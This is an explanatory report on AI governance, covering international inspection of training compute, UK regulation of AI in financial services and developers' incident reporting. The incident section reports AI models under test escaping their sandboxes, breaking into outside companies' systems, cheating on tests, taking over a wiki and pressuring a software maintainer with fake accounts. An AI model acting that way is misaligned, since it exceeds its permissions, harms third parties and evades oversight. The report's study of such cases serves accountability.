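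An international AI board would have a harder job than the comparison with finance suggests. The Financial Stability Board monitors risks and makes recommendations, which its members carry out with powers they already have over banks. Few governments have such powers over AI developers. A board that tested unreleased models would also need access to them, and American companies develop most of the leading models.

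| Effort | Does it bind? | Who checks? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | Nobody | None in particular |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | No | Nobody yet | Models escaping human control |
| US–China incident channel | Political promise by both governments | Each government | AI incidents |
| US–China understanding on military AI | No written text | Nobody | Military operations without human approval |
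| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Independent evaluators, if developers admit them | Cyberattack, weapons and loss of control |
| Guterres's framework | Not yet drafted | Independent oversight, still undefined | AI risks in general |
| EU's global pact | Not yet negotiated | Undecided | Powerful models released without enough testing |
| Technology Stability Board | Not yet created | The board | Models that don't do what people intended |

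### What it would take to check an agreement

If countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 operations without first showing it to inspectors, the inspectors would need to know who was using how much computing power, and for what.

Large training runs are hard to hide completely. If one advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible figure for training, then 30,000 of them would need:

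10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 × 10^6 seconds, or about 96 days

A building with that many chips uses tens of megawatts of electricity, so inspectors could probably find it from sales records, power supplies and satellite images. But they could not tell from outside what the chips were doing, because training one model with 10^26 operations looks much like training ten smaller ones or answering customers' questions. A developer could also spread the work over several sites. Inspectors would need trustworthy records from the chips, or access to the developer's logs, to find out.

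There is little international monitoring of advanced chips and large AI models. US export controls give the American government some information about where advanced chips go, but it doesn't share that information through any common inspection system, and the controls are meant to keep China behind. The EU requires developers to notify it about their largest models, but its most demanding requirements depend on what developers report about themselves, as the November open letter warned.

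Evaluation results are somewhat easier to check, if a second laboratory can get the same model and repeat the test under the same conditions. Government institutes already have much of the expertise, but they lack a right of access to the model, an agreed method, and proof that the version they test is the one the company uses.

Inspection would be the hardest part of an international AI agreement. The IAEA's inspectors can visit declared nuclear sites, measure the material there and compare it with the country's records. Uranium is bulky, and enriching it takes large facilities. But someone can copy a model's weights onto a few drives and run them in another country the same day, so inspectors could not rely on counting alone. They would need continuing access to data centres, and the sites that countries most want to hide might be military ones.

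No international body has a right to enter a developer's offices or data centres. The closest equivalent is the access that companies have voluntarily given METR and other private assessors, which each company could withdraw. A US–China deal would require each government to let the other's experts, or people both trusted, see some of its most valuable technology. Trump rejected that in September, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

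## Should duties fall on developers or on the firms that use their models?

Financial supervisors hold banks and insurers responsible for the AI they use, while the EU and three American states put duties on the companies that train the most capable models. Both approaches can apply to the same model, but when something goes wrong, a regulator with limited staff has to decide which company to question first, and a customer who loses money needs to know who owes compensation.

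British finance is a good test of this disagreement. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises thousands of firms that use AI but has no general power over developers, and many consumers now ask developers' chatbots directly about money.

### The case for duties on user firms

A firm that uses a general-purpose model knows what it is using the model for, while the developer can't predict whether the next question will be about a school essay or a pension. A bank that puts the model in its pensions app, for example, knows who its customers are and which questions a person should answer. It can limit the chatbot to certain subjects, check its answers against the customer's records and switch the chatbot off.

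The bank already answers to a regulator and to its customers. The Consumer Duty requires British firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named managers personally accountable. Both apply to a firm's use of AI. The FCA says it plans no extra regulations for AI because it wants firms to have the flexibility to adapt.

### The case for duties on developers

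Only the developer can retrain the model. If a model is wrong about pension tax, a bank can block the subject or give the chatbot a correct reference text, but the error remains for the model's other users. A developer's update can also change answers in many banks' apps at once. An October 2025 opinion article, *The FCA's refusal to regulate AI*, argues that the FCA's approach pushes the problem onto City firms.

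Many people also use models directly, without a supervised firm in between. *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), by the Gibraltar law firm Hassans, points out that many of them have their first personal conversation about money with a chatbot, for free. Strict duties on banks could increase this use by making banks' own tools more cautious than unregulated ones.

However, Hassans thinks regulating every general-purpose model as if it were a financial firm would be unworkable and would probably lead to models that refuse questions about money. That would be a loss, since only about 9% of British consumers use regulated financial advice.

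### The Treasury Committee and "wait and see"

The House of Commons Treasury Committee spent almost a year examining whether British regulators were doing enough about AI in financial services. It received 84 written submissions, as well as letters from six AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see approach" and concluded that they "are not doing enough to manage the risks" (Jones, *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*, 2026). The harms it listed included unexplained decisions, the exclusion of disadvantaged customers, fraud, and unregulated advice from tools such as ChatGPT (SCL, *Treasury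 Committee says AI in financial services risk harms*, 2026). The FCA can make a bank explain its decisions, but it has much less power over what ChatGPT tells people.

The committee wanted AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks. It also wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026).

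The Bank of England rejected the "wait-and-see" description. In a letter the committee published in April, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said the Bank was already running scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). But simulating AI's effects on a market is different from testing whether particular firms could withstand them.

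The FCA promised in March to publish examples of good and poor practice, and did so on 19 October with 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA met the committee's deadline but only partly answered its question about senior managers. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand AI risks and seek expertise where they need it, but they still have to judge how much understanding is enough.

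### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could transform retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. His remit excluded wholesale markets, where institutions mostly deal with each other (FCA, *Mills Review to consider how AI will reshape retail financial services*, 2026). His team gathered 140 written submissions, held eight focus groups in London and Leeds, and commissioned an online survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts. Mills presented the results on 6 July in *The Mills Review* (2026).

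Mills describes five levels of autonomy, named after the role a person keeps as AI does more. He then considers where existing rules come under strain.

| Person's role | What the AI does | Senior Managers Regime | Regulatory perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Works | Works |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with the person | Works | Becoming complicated |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Works | Under pressure |
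| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorise | Becoming complicated | Under pressure |
| Observer | Acts within agreed limits while the person monitors | Under pressure | May no longer fit |

The regulatory perimeter, which determines who the rules cover, comes under strain earlier than the rules for managers. This suggests that duties on firms that use AI models work fairly well for the firms they cover, and that the more urgent problem is who they leave out.

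Mills expects four shifts by 2030. Firms will use AI in almost every function, from customer support to insurance claims. Consumers will delegate tasks such as finding a better savings account to AI agents. Whoever controls those agents could gain market power by influencing which products people see, while firms come to depend on a few large suppliers of models and computing. Finally, AI will speed up fraud, cyberattacks and the defences against them.

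He makes seven main recommendations for the FCA to consider:

1. Review the regulatory perimeter, starting with general-purpose models.
2. Coordinate more closely with other authorities, and plan a joint response to AI incidents that affect many firms.
3. Monitor how much firms let AI do by itself, and clarify how existing rules apply.
4. Expand its AI Lab so that it can assess models independently.
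5. Lead work on how AI agents identify themselves, prove what a customer has authorised, and fit into the rules on liability.
6. Use AI in its own supervision to find problems across many firms, with people still making the decisions.
7. Bring partners together to develop a free AI service that offers impartial financial information and guidance.

Mills concludes that the existing framework is sound overall, and reports that no firm wanted to change the accountability model for senior managers. The firms' views are weak support for his conclusion, because a firm has little to gain by telling its regulator that it wants less accountability. Early in the project, Mills had also said in a speech published by the FCA that the review "does not change our regulatory approach".

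### Who would let AI handle their money

In the survey, 36% of people said they would use AI that only assists them, 30% AI that acts with their permission, and 20% AI that acts by itself within goals they had set. In response to another question, 24% said nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services.

People's reactions to imaginary products are a poor guide to what they will do, so figures on current behaviour are more useful. Of the 92% who do at least one personal finance activity, such as budgeting or investing, 16% already use AI to help, or about 15% of everyone surveyed. One in five of these AI users have uploaded personal data or documents, such as bank statements.

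Only 40% of respondents knew that they would have no formal recourse if advice from a general-purpose AI service went wrong. The rest believed that protections existed or didn't know whether they did. People in the focus groups often assumed that safeguards were in place.

### Moving the perimeter

Mills recommended that the FCA examine within three to six months whether the perimeter still works for general-purpose models, which would mean finishing by early January 2027. He wanted the FCA to look at how people use chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm results. The FCA could then clarify its guidance, leave the perimeter as it is, or recommend that the government change it, since the FCA cannot do so itself.

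One difficult legal question is whether a developer gives advice "by way of business", which Mills explains as meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. A developer may answer pension questions every day for paying subscribers, but it did not set out to be a financial adviser. The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett (2026) argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this position deserves serious scrutiny, but acknowledges legal complications.

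The Treasury could take a middle course by using the Designated Activities Regime, which lets it regulate a specific activity without requiring the company to get full authorisation. A rule might, for example, cover only a chatbot's personal recommendations about pensions. This would meet much of Hassans's objection, although a cautious developer might still make its chatbot refuse pension questions.

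### What the FCA has done since

In October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's fuller response in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). The FCA was working on six of the seven recommendations, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). It decided to build on existing projects rather than create the free public service. According to COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice*, Rusu said the FCA's answer on the perimeter was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clearer.

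The FCA also called on AI providers to add clear and consistent disclaimers. These could correct the misunderstanding that the survey found by making it clear to savers that nobody will pay compensation, but they do not give anyone a reason to improve the advice.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, was firmer. A company whose agent makes payments, arranges credit or gives financial advice is not exempt just because it calls itself a technology provider, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The FCA said it would use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary, and announced a "policy sprint" on agents.

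Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain the same day. Seers reported in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse* that the American version can read users' bank balances and offer personalised budgeting advice, but the British version can't. Meta said it would connect Muse to British banks only after speaking to regulators and getting any licences it needed.

This is good evidence that the existing perimeter can influence a developer. The drawback is that British users don't get help that Americans do. The perimeter has also influenced only what Meta offers, so people can still type their balances into another chatbot and ask what to do.

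### Dangers that no single firm can prevent

Some dangers remain even if every firm that uses a model meets its duties. In *Agents of change*, a June speech to central bankers, Breeden (2026) asked whether technology-neutral rules, which apply whatever tools a firm uses, were still sufficient. Trading was one of her examples. Suppose 30 funds use agents built on the same model, and all the agents read the same headline and sell within seconds. Each fund could show its supervisor that selling was reasonable, but the market might still crash.

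Breeden suggested that markets might need "kill switches" to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. These would resemble the circuit breakers that exchanges already use when prices fall sharply. The Bank, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are also experimenting with simulations to learn which features of AI agents make them act alike.

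A switch could limit the damage before anyone had worked out whether the developer or the funds were at fault. But somebody would have to judge whether a model was faulty or reacting justifiably to bad news, and a halt would trap investors who needed to sell. There is still time to work this out, because trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to Breeden.

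Britain already has a law that could help if the same model failed at many banks. Under the critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system. The FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England then oversee the services it provides to financial firms, while each firm stays responsible for its own preparations. The regime is technology-neutral, so the Treasury could designate an AI developer that met the criteria. In June, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, identified reliance on AI developers as a growing source of systemic risk, according to Charltons Quantum.

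The regime makes sense for outages, since a bank can prepare for a developer's failure but can't prevent it. But it covers only systemic dangers, so it would not apply to a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad advice without disrupting any bank. Mills therefore recommended that the FCA consider asking the government for wider powers.

### Who answers for bad pension advice

Suppose Anna, who is 57, has £200,000 in a pension and no other income. A chatbot recommends that she take it all out at once and wrongly tells her she will owe no tax. A quarter of the money is tax-free, but the other £150,000 counts as income for a single year. At current rates in England, she owes about £54,000. If she instead took £20,000 a year for ten years, she would pay about £5,000 in total, ignoring investment growth.

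If Anna asked through her bank's app, the bank is responsible. A personal recommendation like this is likely to be regulated advice, so the bank needed permission to give it and had to make sure it suited her. The FCA holds the bank and its senior managers responsible even if another company built the model. Anna can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order compensation. The bank might recover some of the money from the developer, depending on their contract.

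If she got the same answer directly from the developer's chatbot, then "for most purposes nobody is answerable", according to Hassans. She couldn't take the complaint to the ombudsman. She could sue the developer, and Mills says consumer law may sometimes help. But he also cites a Law Commission finding that its effectiveness can depend on the context. Stronger duties for frontier developers, like those in the EU, would help her little, because they mainly address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

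| | Through the bank's app | Directly from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who is answerable to Anna? | The bank | Usually nobody, unless she wins in court |
| Can the ombudsman help? | Yes | No |
| Whom can the FCA hold responsible? | The bank and its senior managers | Nobody, if the chatbot's answer is not regulated advice |
| Who can retrain the model? | The developer | The developer |

The bank has to pay for an error that only the developer can remove from the model, and the developer may never have to share that cost. The bank has some influence because it can demand better contract terms or change suppliers, but Anna has almost none.

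A supervised firm is involved even when Anna asks the chatbot directly, because her pension provider has to pay out the money. The provider's duty to avoid foreseeable harm gives it a reason to warn her about the tax before paying. The FCA also expects firms to have worked out how to recognise an AI agent sending instructions for a customer, and what the customer has allowed it to do. But a provider that gave Anna a clear warning and then followed her instructions would probably owe her nothing.

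### What evidence would decide the question

Consumer groups told Mills about several cases in which people made poor financial decisions because of wrong or incomplete AI answers. The cases show that such harm occurs, but not how common it is or who could have prevented it.

To help decide where duties should fall, the FCA could put 1,000 pension questions to several banks' apps that use the same model, and to the developer's own chatbot. If the same serious errors appeared everywhere, banks' controls would not be enough and the case for duties on developers would be stronger. If good controls removed most errors, it would make sense to keep the main duties on banks and concentrate on people who use chatbots directly. An expanded AI Lab could run this test.

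Researchers should also compare using a chatbot with what people would otherwise do. Most savers don't have a regulated adviser, so the alternative may be a web search, a friend's opinion or a guess. If chatbot users generally make better decisions, rules that cause chatbots to refuse money questions could do more harm than good. The comparison should include the worst losses as well as the average result, because small gains for many people could keep the average positive even if a few lost their retirement savings.

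Disclaimers also need to be tested. A developer could show a disclaimer to a randomly chosen half of its users, then compare how many in each half understood that they had no recourse and how many checked the answer elsewhere. If the disclaimer made little difference, the FCA would have a weaker argument for leaving the regulatory perimeter unchanged.

Better reporting would provide evidence about banks. The FCA said in October that firms' incident reports must include significant AI failures and near misses, although the reporting rules that start in March 2027 leave out near misses. Those reports would still not cover people who use a chatbot directly, so to find out how many have losses like Anna's, the FCA would need to survey consumers regularly or get data from developers.

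## Can authorities rely on what developers tell them?

Regulators who get their information about AI from developers have to decide how far to trust that information. Only the developer has the full records of a model's testing, and it largely chooses what to tell outsiders and when.

Some argue that voluntary disclosure works well enough, because engineers may describe a mistake more fully if they don't expect a prosecutor to read their account, and a company has less reason to look for problems if it fears being fined for what it finds. Others argue that reporting, audits and inspections must be compulsory, because a company with bad news has reasons to keep quiet and authorities can't ask about an incident they don't know about.

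Between July and September 2026, four leading developers confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. How these cases came to light is the best evidence so far on whether voluntary disclosure is enough.

### What happened, and who revealed it

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for the test answers. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

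OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face a day later. The company quickly notified Hugging Face and went public, on 21 July. But its first announcement credited its own security team with the discovery and did not mention any earlier warnings (OpenAI, 2026). Five weeks later, OpenAI added in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen models reaching the internet without permission in late May. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July had not understood what this meant, and testing resumed. An alert in June had not stopped the testing either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

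OpenAI may not have worked this out by 21 July, but an official who relied on the first announcement would have thought the company had caught the problem much sooner than it did.

The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three cases by the next day, the earliest from April. One model took several hundred rows of data from a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Another uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it. The third broke into an unrelated company but stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in a set-up built by an outside partner left them connected.

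Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It had reached only two of the three organisations by then, and neither had noticed the break-in.

This account also needed correcting. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed. In July it had called the cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. But on 9 September it concluded that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

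Much less is public about the other two companies. Meta confirmed a case in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

During a July test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported the incident on 4 August and published a longer investigation in October. It says no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access for this test. Government testers can therefore lose control of a model too, which matters when people propose compulsory testing as the remedy.

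In another OpenAI case, the company's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts on it, mostly messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company's leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

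| Case | When it happened | Who revealed it | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 and 21 July |
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | Anthropic | 30 July |
| AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 | July | The institute | 4 August |
| Meta | During testing | Meta confirmed it | August |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers, then OpenAI | Confirmed 5 September |
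| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Anthropic | 9 September |
| Google | During testing | Google confirmed it | September |

### What developers have to report

By the summer of 2026, the EU and California required developers to report some incidents. New York and Illinois will require this from January 2027.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
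| EU | A serious incident involving a systemic-risk model | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice sets deadlines by type of harm | AI Office | Nothing automatically |
| California | Death or injury after a loss of control or the theft of a model; catastrophic harm; or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
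| New York | Close to California's | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Illinois | Close to California's | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |

Under the EU's Code, signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without doing measurable damage, like the agents on the German wiki. OpenAI sent the Commission a report about the wiki, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

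Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the 72 hours in Illinois start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If someone's life is in immediate danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another public safety authority.

It is fair to start a reporting deadline when the developer learns of an incident, since nobody can report what they don't know. But the length of the deadline then matters less, because discovery can take much longer. Anthropic took more than six months to discover its January case, so whether it then had three days or 15 to report it makes little difference.

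### A model under test enters a bank

Suppose that in February 2027, when all four laws apply, a large American developer is testing an unreleased frontier model. The model escapes, enters a Frankfurt bank's systems, copies some account records and stops. Nobody is hurt, payments continue and the bank notices nothing. Ten days later, the developer finds evidence of the intrusion in its logs.

Whether EU law requires a report depends on how broad the AI Act's testing exemption is. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the reporting duty covers only developers of models already on the market. On his reading, the developer probably would not have to report. In *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP article published by The New Indian Express, Regnier defended the Commission's view that the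 Act applies once a loss of control affects the EU market. If so, a signatory to the Code would probably have five days to report the breach.

California's law would probably not require a report. Nobody was injured and the damage is far below $1 billion, so the only remaining trigger is deception. If the model used a connection that someone had left open, as in Anthropic's cases, it deceived nobody. If it got around the developer's controls, as OpenAI's models did, lawyers could argue over whether that counts as deceiving the developer and whether it made a catastrophe materially more likely. The New York and Illinois laws would probably not require a report either, so their shorter deadlines would make no difference.

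The bank might never find out about the break-in, and it can't report what it hasn't noticed. The four laws send developers' reports to public authorities instead of to victims. The US government imposes no general reporting duty, and its framework for testing new models is secret.

This is a serious gap, because a break-in that hurts nobody gives regulators a chance to act before a more damaging one. Legislators could close it by requiring developers to report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, even if it does no harm, and to tell the victim. They would have to exclude trivial cases. For example, OpenAI found that its models had also used a handful of exposed accounts on other services, and had only read data from two of them. If every developer reported every such event, the 40 or so people in the AI Office's safety unit could have little time for other work.

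Developers might accept a common rule. In September, OpenAI asked Washington to lead an international effort on AI standards, starting with incident reporting (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks Washington to lead a global AI standards push*).

### What the EU knew

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained in July that an AI agent had broken into another company's systems and that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported the remark days before the Commission gained the power to fine developers.

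The AI Office may have known more than Benifei did, because it doesn't have to share confidential reports with members of Parliament. But the Commission has since admitted that its own information was incomplete. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said it lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

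The Commission had first asked informally. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

On Friday 6 November the office sent both companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and where the EU was affected. Uuk recounts that it also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

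Developers had been legally required to report serious incidents for 15 months, but the regulator still had to ask how many there had been.

### Evidence for trusting developers

Anthropic began its search without a complaint from a victim or an order from a regulator. It could have kept the results to itself, at least for a while, since the two victims it reached had noticed nothing. After finding the fourth case, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of its models' actions and reported no other cases that were as serious.

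Anthropic also published unfavorable figures about its own models. In a simulated repeat of part of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

OpenAI was similarly frank by the end of August, acknowledging that some of its training had reinforced the kind of cheating that contributed to the break-in. It also let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own report.

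One company's openness can also encourage others to be open. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and it urged other developers to do the same. A law that punished OpenAI heavily for its first announcement might have prevented what followed.

In September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Delaying a flagship model is expensive, so this is better evidence of good faith than a promise would be. But OpenAI judged the model by its own standards and tests, so outsiders can't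 tell whether a model that narrowly passed was much safer.

All this evidence is biased because the public can see only the companies that spoke up. A developer that found a break-in in its records and said nothing would look the same as one that had found nothing.

### Evidence for outside checks

An honest company can still give a regulator bad information if it doesn't know what its models have done. In 2026 this was a more common problem than dishonesty. OpenAI's managers didn't know what one of their teams had seen in May, and Anthropic's first search missed a case. Outsiders discovered both the Hugging Face break-in and the takeover of the wiki.

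In October, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

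METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have reached the right conclusion about the risk but been too optimistic about the safeguards. That matters more with each new model, because the protection provided by models' limited abilities won't last.

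Supporters of voluntary arrangements can fairly point out that METR learned this because Anthropic gave it access, which shows that outside assessors can be useful without a law. But Anthropic chose the assessor, and a company with more to hide could choose not to have one.

Victims have had trouble getting full information too. By 29 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page report on the attack, while OpenAI's latest update was seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the models had done. Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, notes that publishing them would probably expose how the models behave with their safeguards loosened. That is a good reason not to publish everything, but it doesn't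 apply to showing the records to a regulator in confidence.

November's open letter to EU leaders, whose supporters included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called for checks on what developers declare about themselves. For example, a developer works out for itself whether the computing power used to train a model has crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations. If it counted 9 × 10^24 for the main training run and left out another 3 × 10^24 of later training, it would declare the model below the threshold when the true total was 1.2 × 10^25. The AI Office would need the company's computing records to notice, and would first need a reason to ask for them.

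Even with the records, an inspector could easily miss an incident. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. If an inspector had picked 1,000 of those runs at random and read each one perfectly, the chance of finding at least one of the six would have been:

1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,006)^6 ≈ 0.04

That is 4%, and reading 10,000 runs would raise it to about 36%. These incidents are rare and potentially serious, so an inspector would need to search all the records with automated tools rather than rely on spot checks, which suit a factory where faults are common. Illinois's annual audits will be of limited use here unless the auditors search this way too.

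Küsters suggests following the example of aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft. This would suit AI well because the riskiest tests often happen before release. Investigators could also focus on the cause and leave punishment to others, which would partly address the worry that compulsory rules make companies less frank.

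### What would settle it

The Commission already has much of the evidence it needs, because it can compare the incident reports that OpenAI and Anthropic sent before 6 November with the answers they gave on 24 November. If the two match, the reporting duty is working for these companies at least. If the answers include serious incidents in Europe that neither company had reported, the companies either didn't know about them or knew and didn't tell the Commission. The Commission could publish the totals without naming the victims.

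METR's investigation of Anthropic's four cases will be another test. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. If METR finds more cases, or judges the known ones to be much worse than Anthropic did, that would be strong evidence that a company's own search is not enough.

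OpenAI could let an assessor compare the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra with those for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. The assessor could then check whether the company had held both models to the same standard.

Two separate searches of the same records would give a rough estimate of what developers miss. Suppose a developer finds 20 incidents, an outside team finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The outside team's list suggests that the developer catches about two-thirds of incidents, since it found ten of those 15. The estimated total is therefore:

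20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the two teams found 25, so about five would remain undiscovered. That estimate would be too low if both teams used similar AI tools and missed the same things, so the outside team should use different methods.

A duty to report every unauthorised entry, with penalties for concealment, would probably be enough if searches like this kept finding almost nothing new. If they kept finding a third more entries than were already known, authorities would need the right to search the records themselves.

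## One national rulebook or many?

In the EU, one law on general-purpose models applies in all 27 member states. The US states of California, New York and Illinois have each written their own, and since 2025 the White House and some members of Congress have been trying to override such laws with federal law, which is known as pre-emption.

Pre-emption can set a ceiling or a floor. The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states can require employers to pay more. A ceiling stops states from going further than the federal rule, so companies that want identical rules in every state need one.

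### The case for one standard

Matt Schruers runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, he said companies need a consistent standard they can follow in all 50 states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports Schruers's concern that states could define AI products differently. Small businesses would find these differences hardest to afford, and some services might withdraw from the most difficult states.

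Supporters also appeal to national security. Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman from Indiana, said the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* (2026). There is little evidence so far that state laws are having this effect. California's law was in force throughout 2026 and American developers kept releasing new flagship models, though they might have moved faster without it. A better security argument is that a stolen model endangers the whole country, and no state has the federal government's intelligence about foreign hackers.

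### The case for the states

Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's legislature, said in the same debate that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. He was one of 203 state lawmakers who wrote to Congress in June against a proposed three-year freeze on state laws. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), the signatories were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, so the dispute crosses party lines.

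"Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. The AI Security Institute's February estimate that cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months supports him. At that rate, they would double more than seven times during a three-year freeze.

States can also try different rules and let Congress copy the ones that work. For example, Illinois adopted annual audits after New York dropped them, so legislators could compare the results in a few years. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them.

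Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep authority over matters such as child safety, deepfakes and fraud. That is a large concession, because catastrophic risk is the main subject of the three state frontier laws and of much of the bill he proposed in Utah. On those risks, he argues only that states should not have to stop regulating before Congress has put something in place.

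### The attempts so far

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium would have had the force of a statute, unlike any later attempt to block state AI laws.

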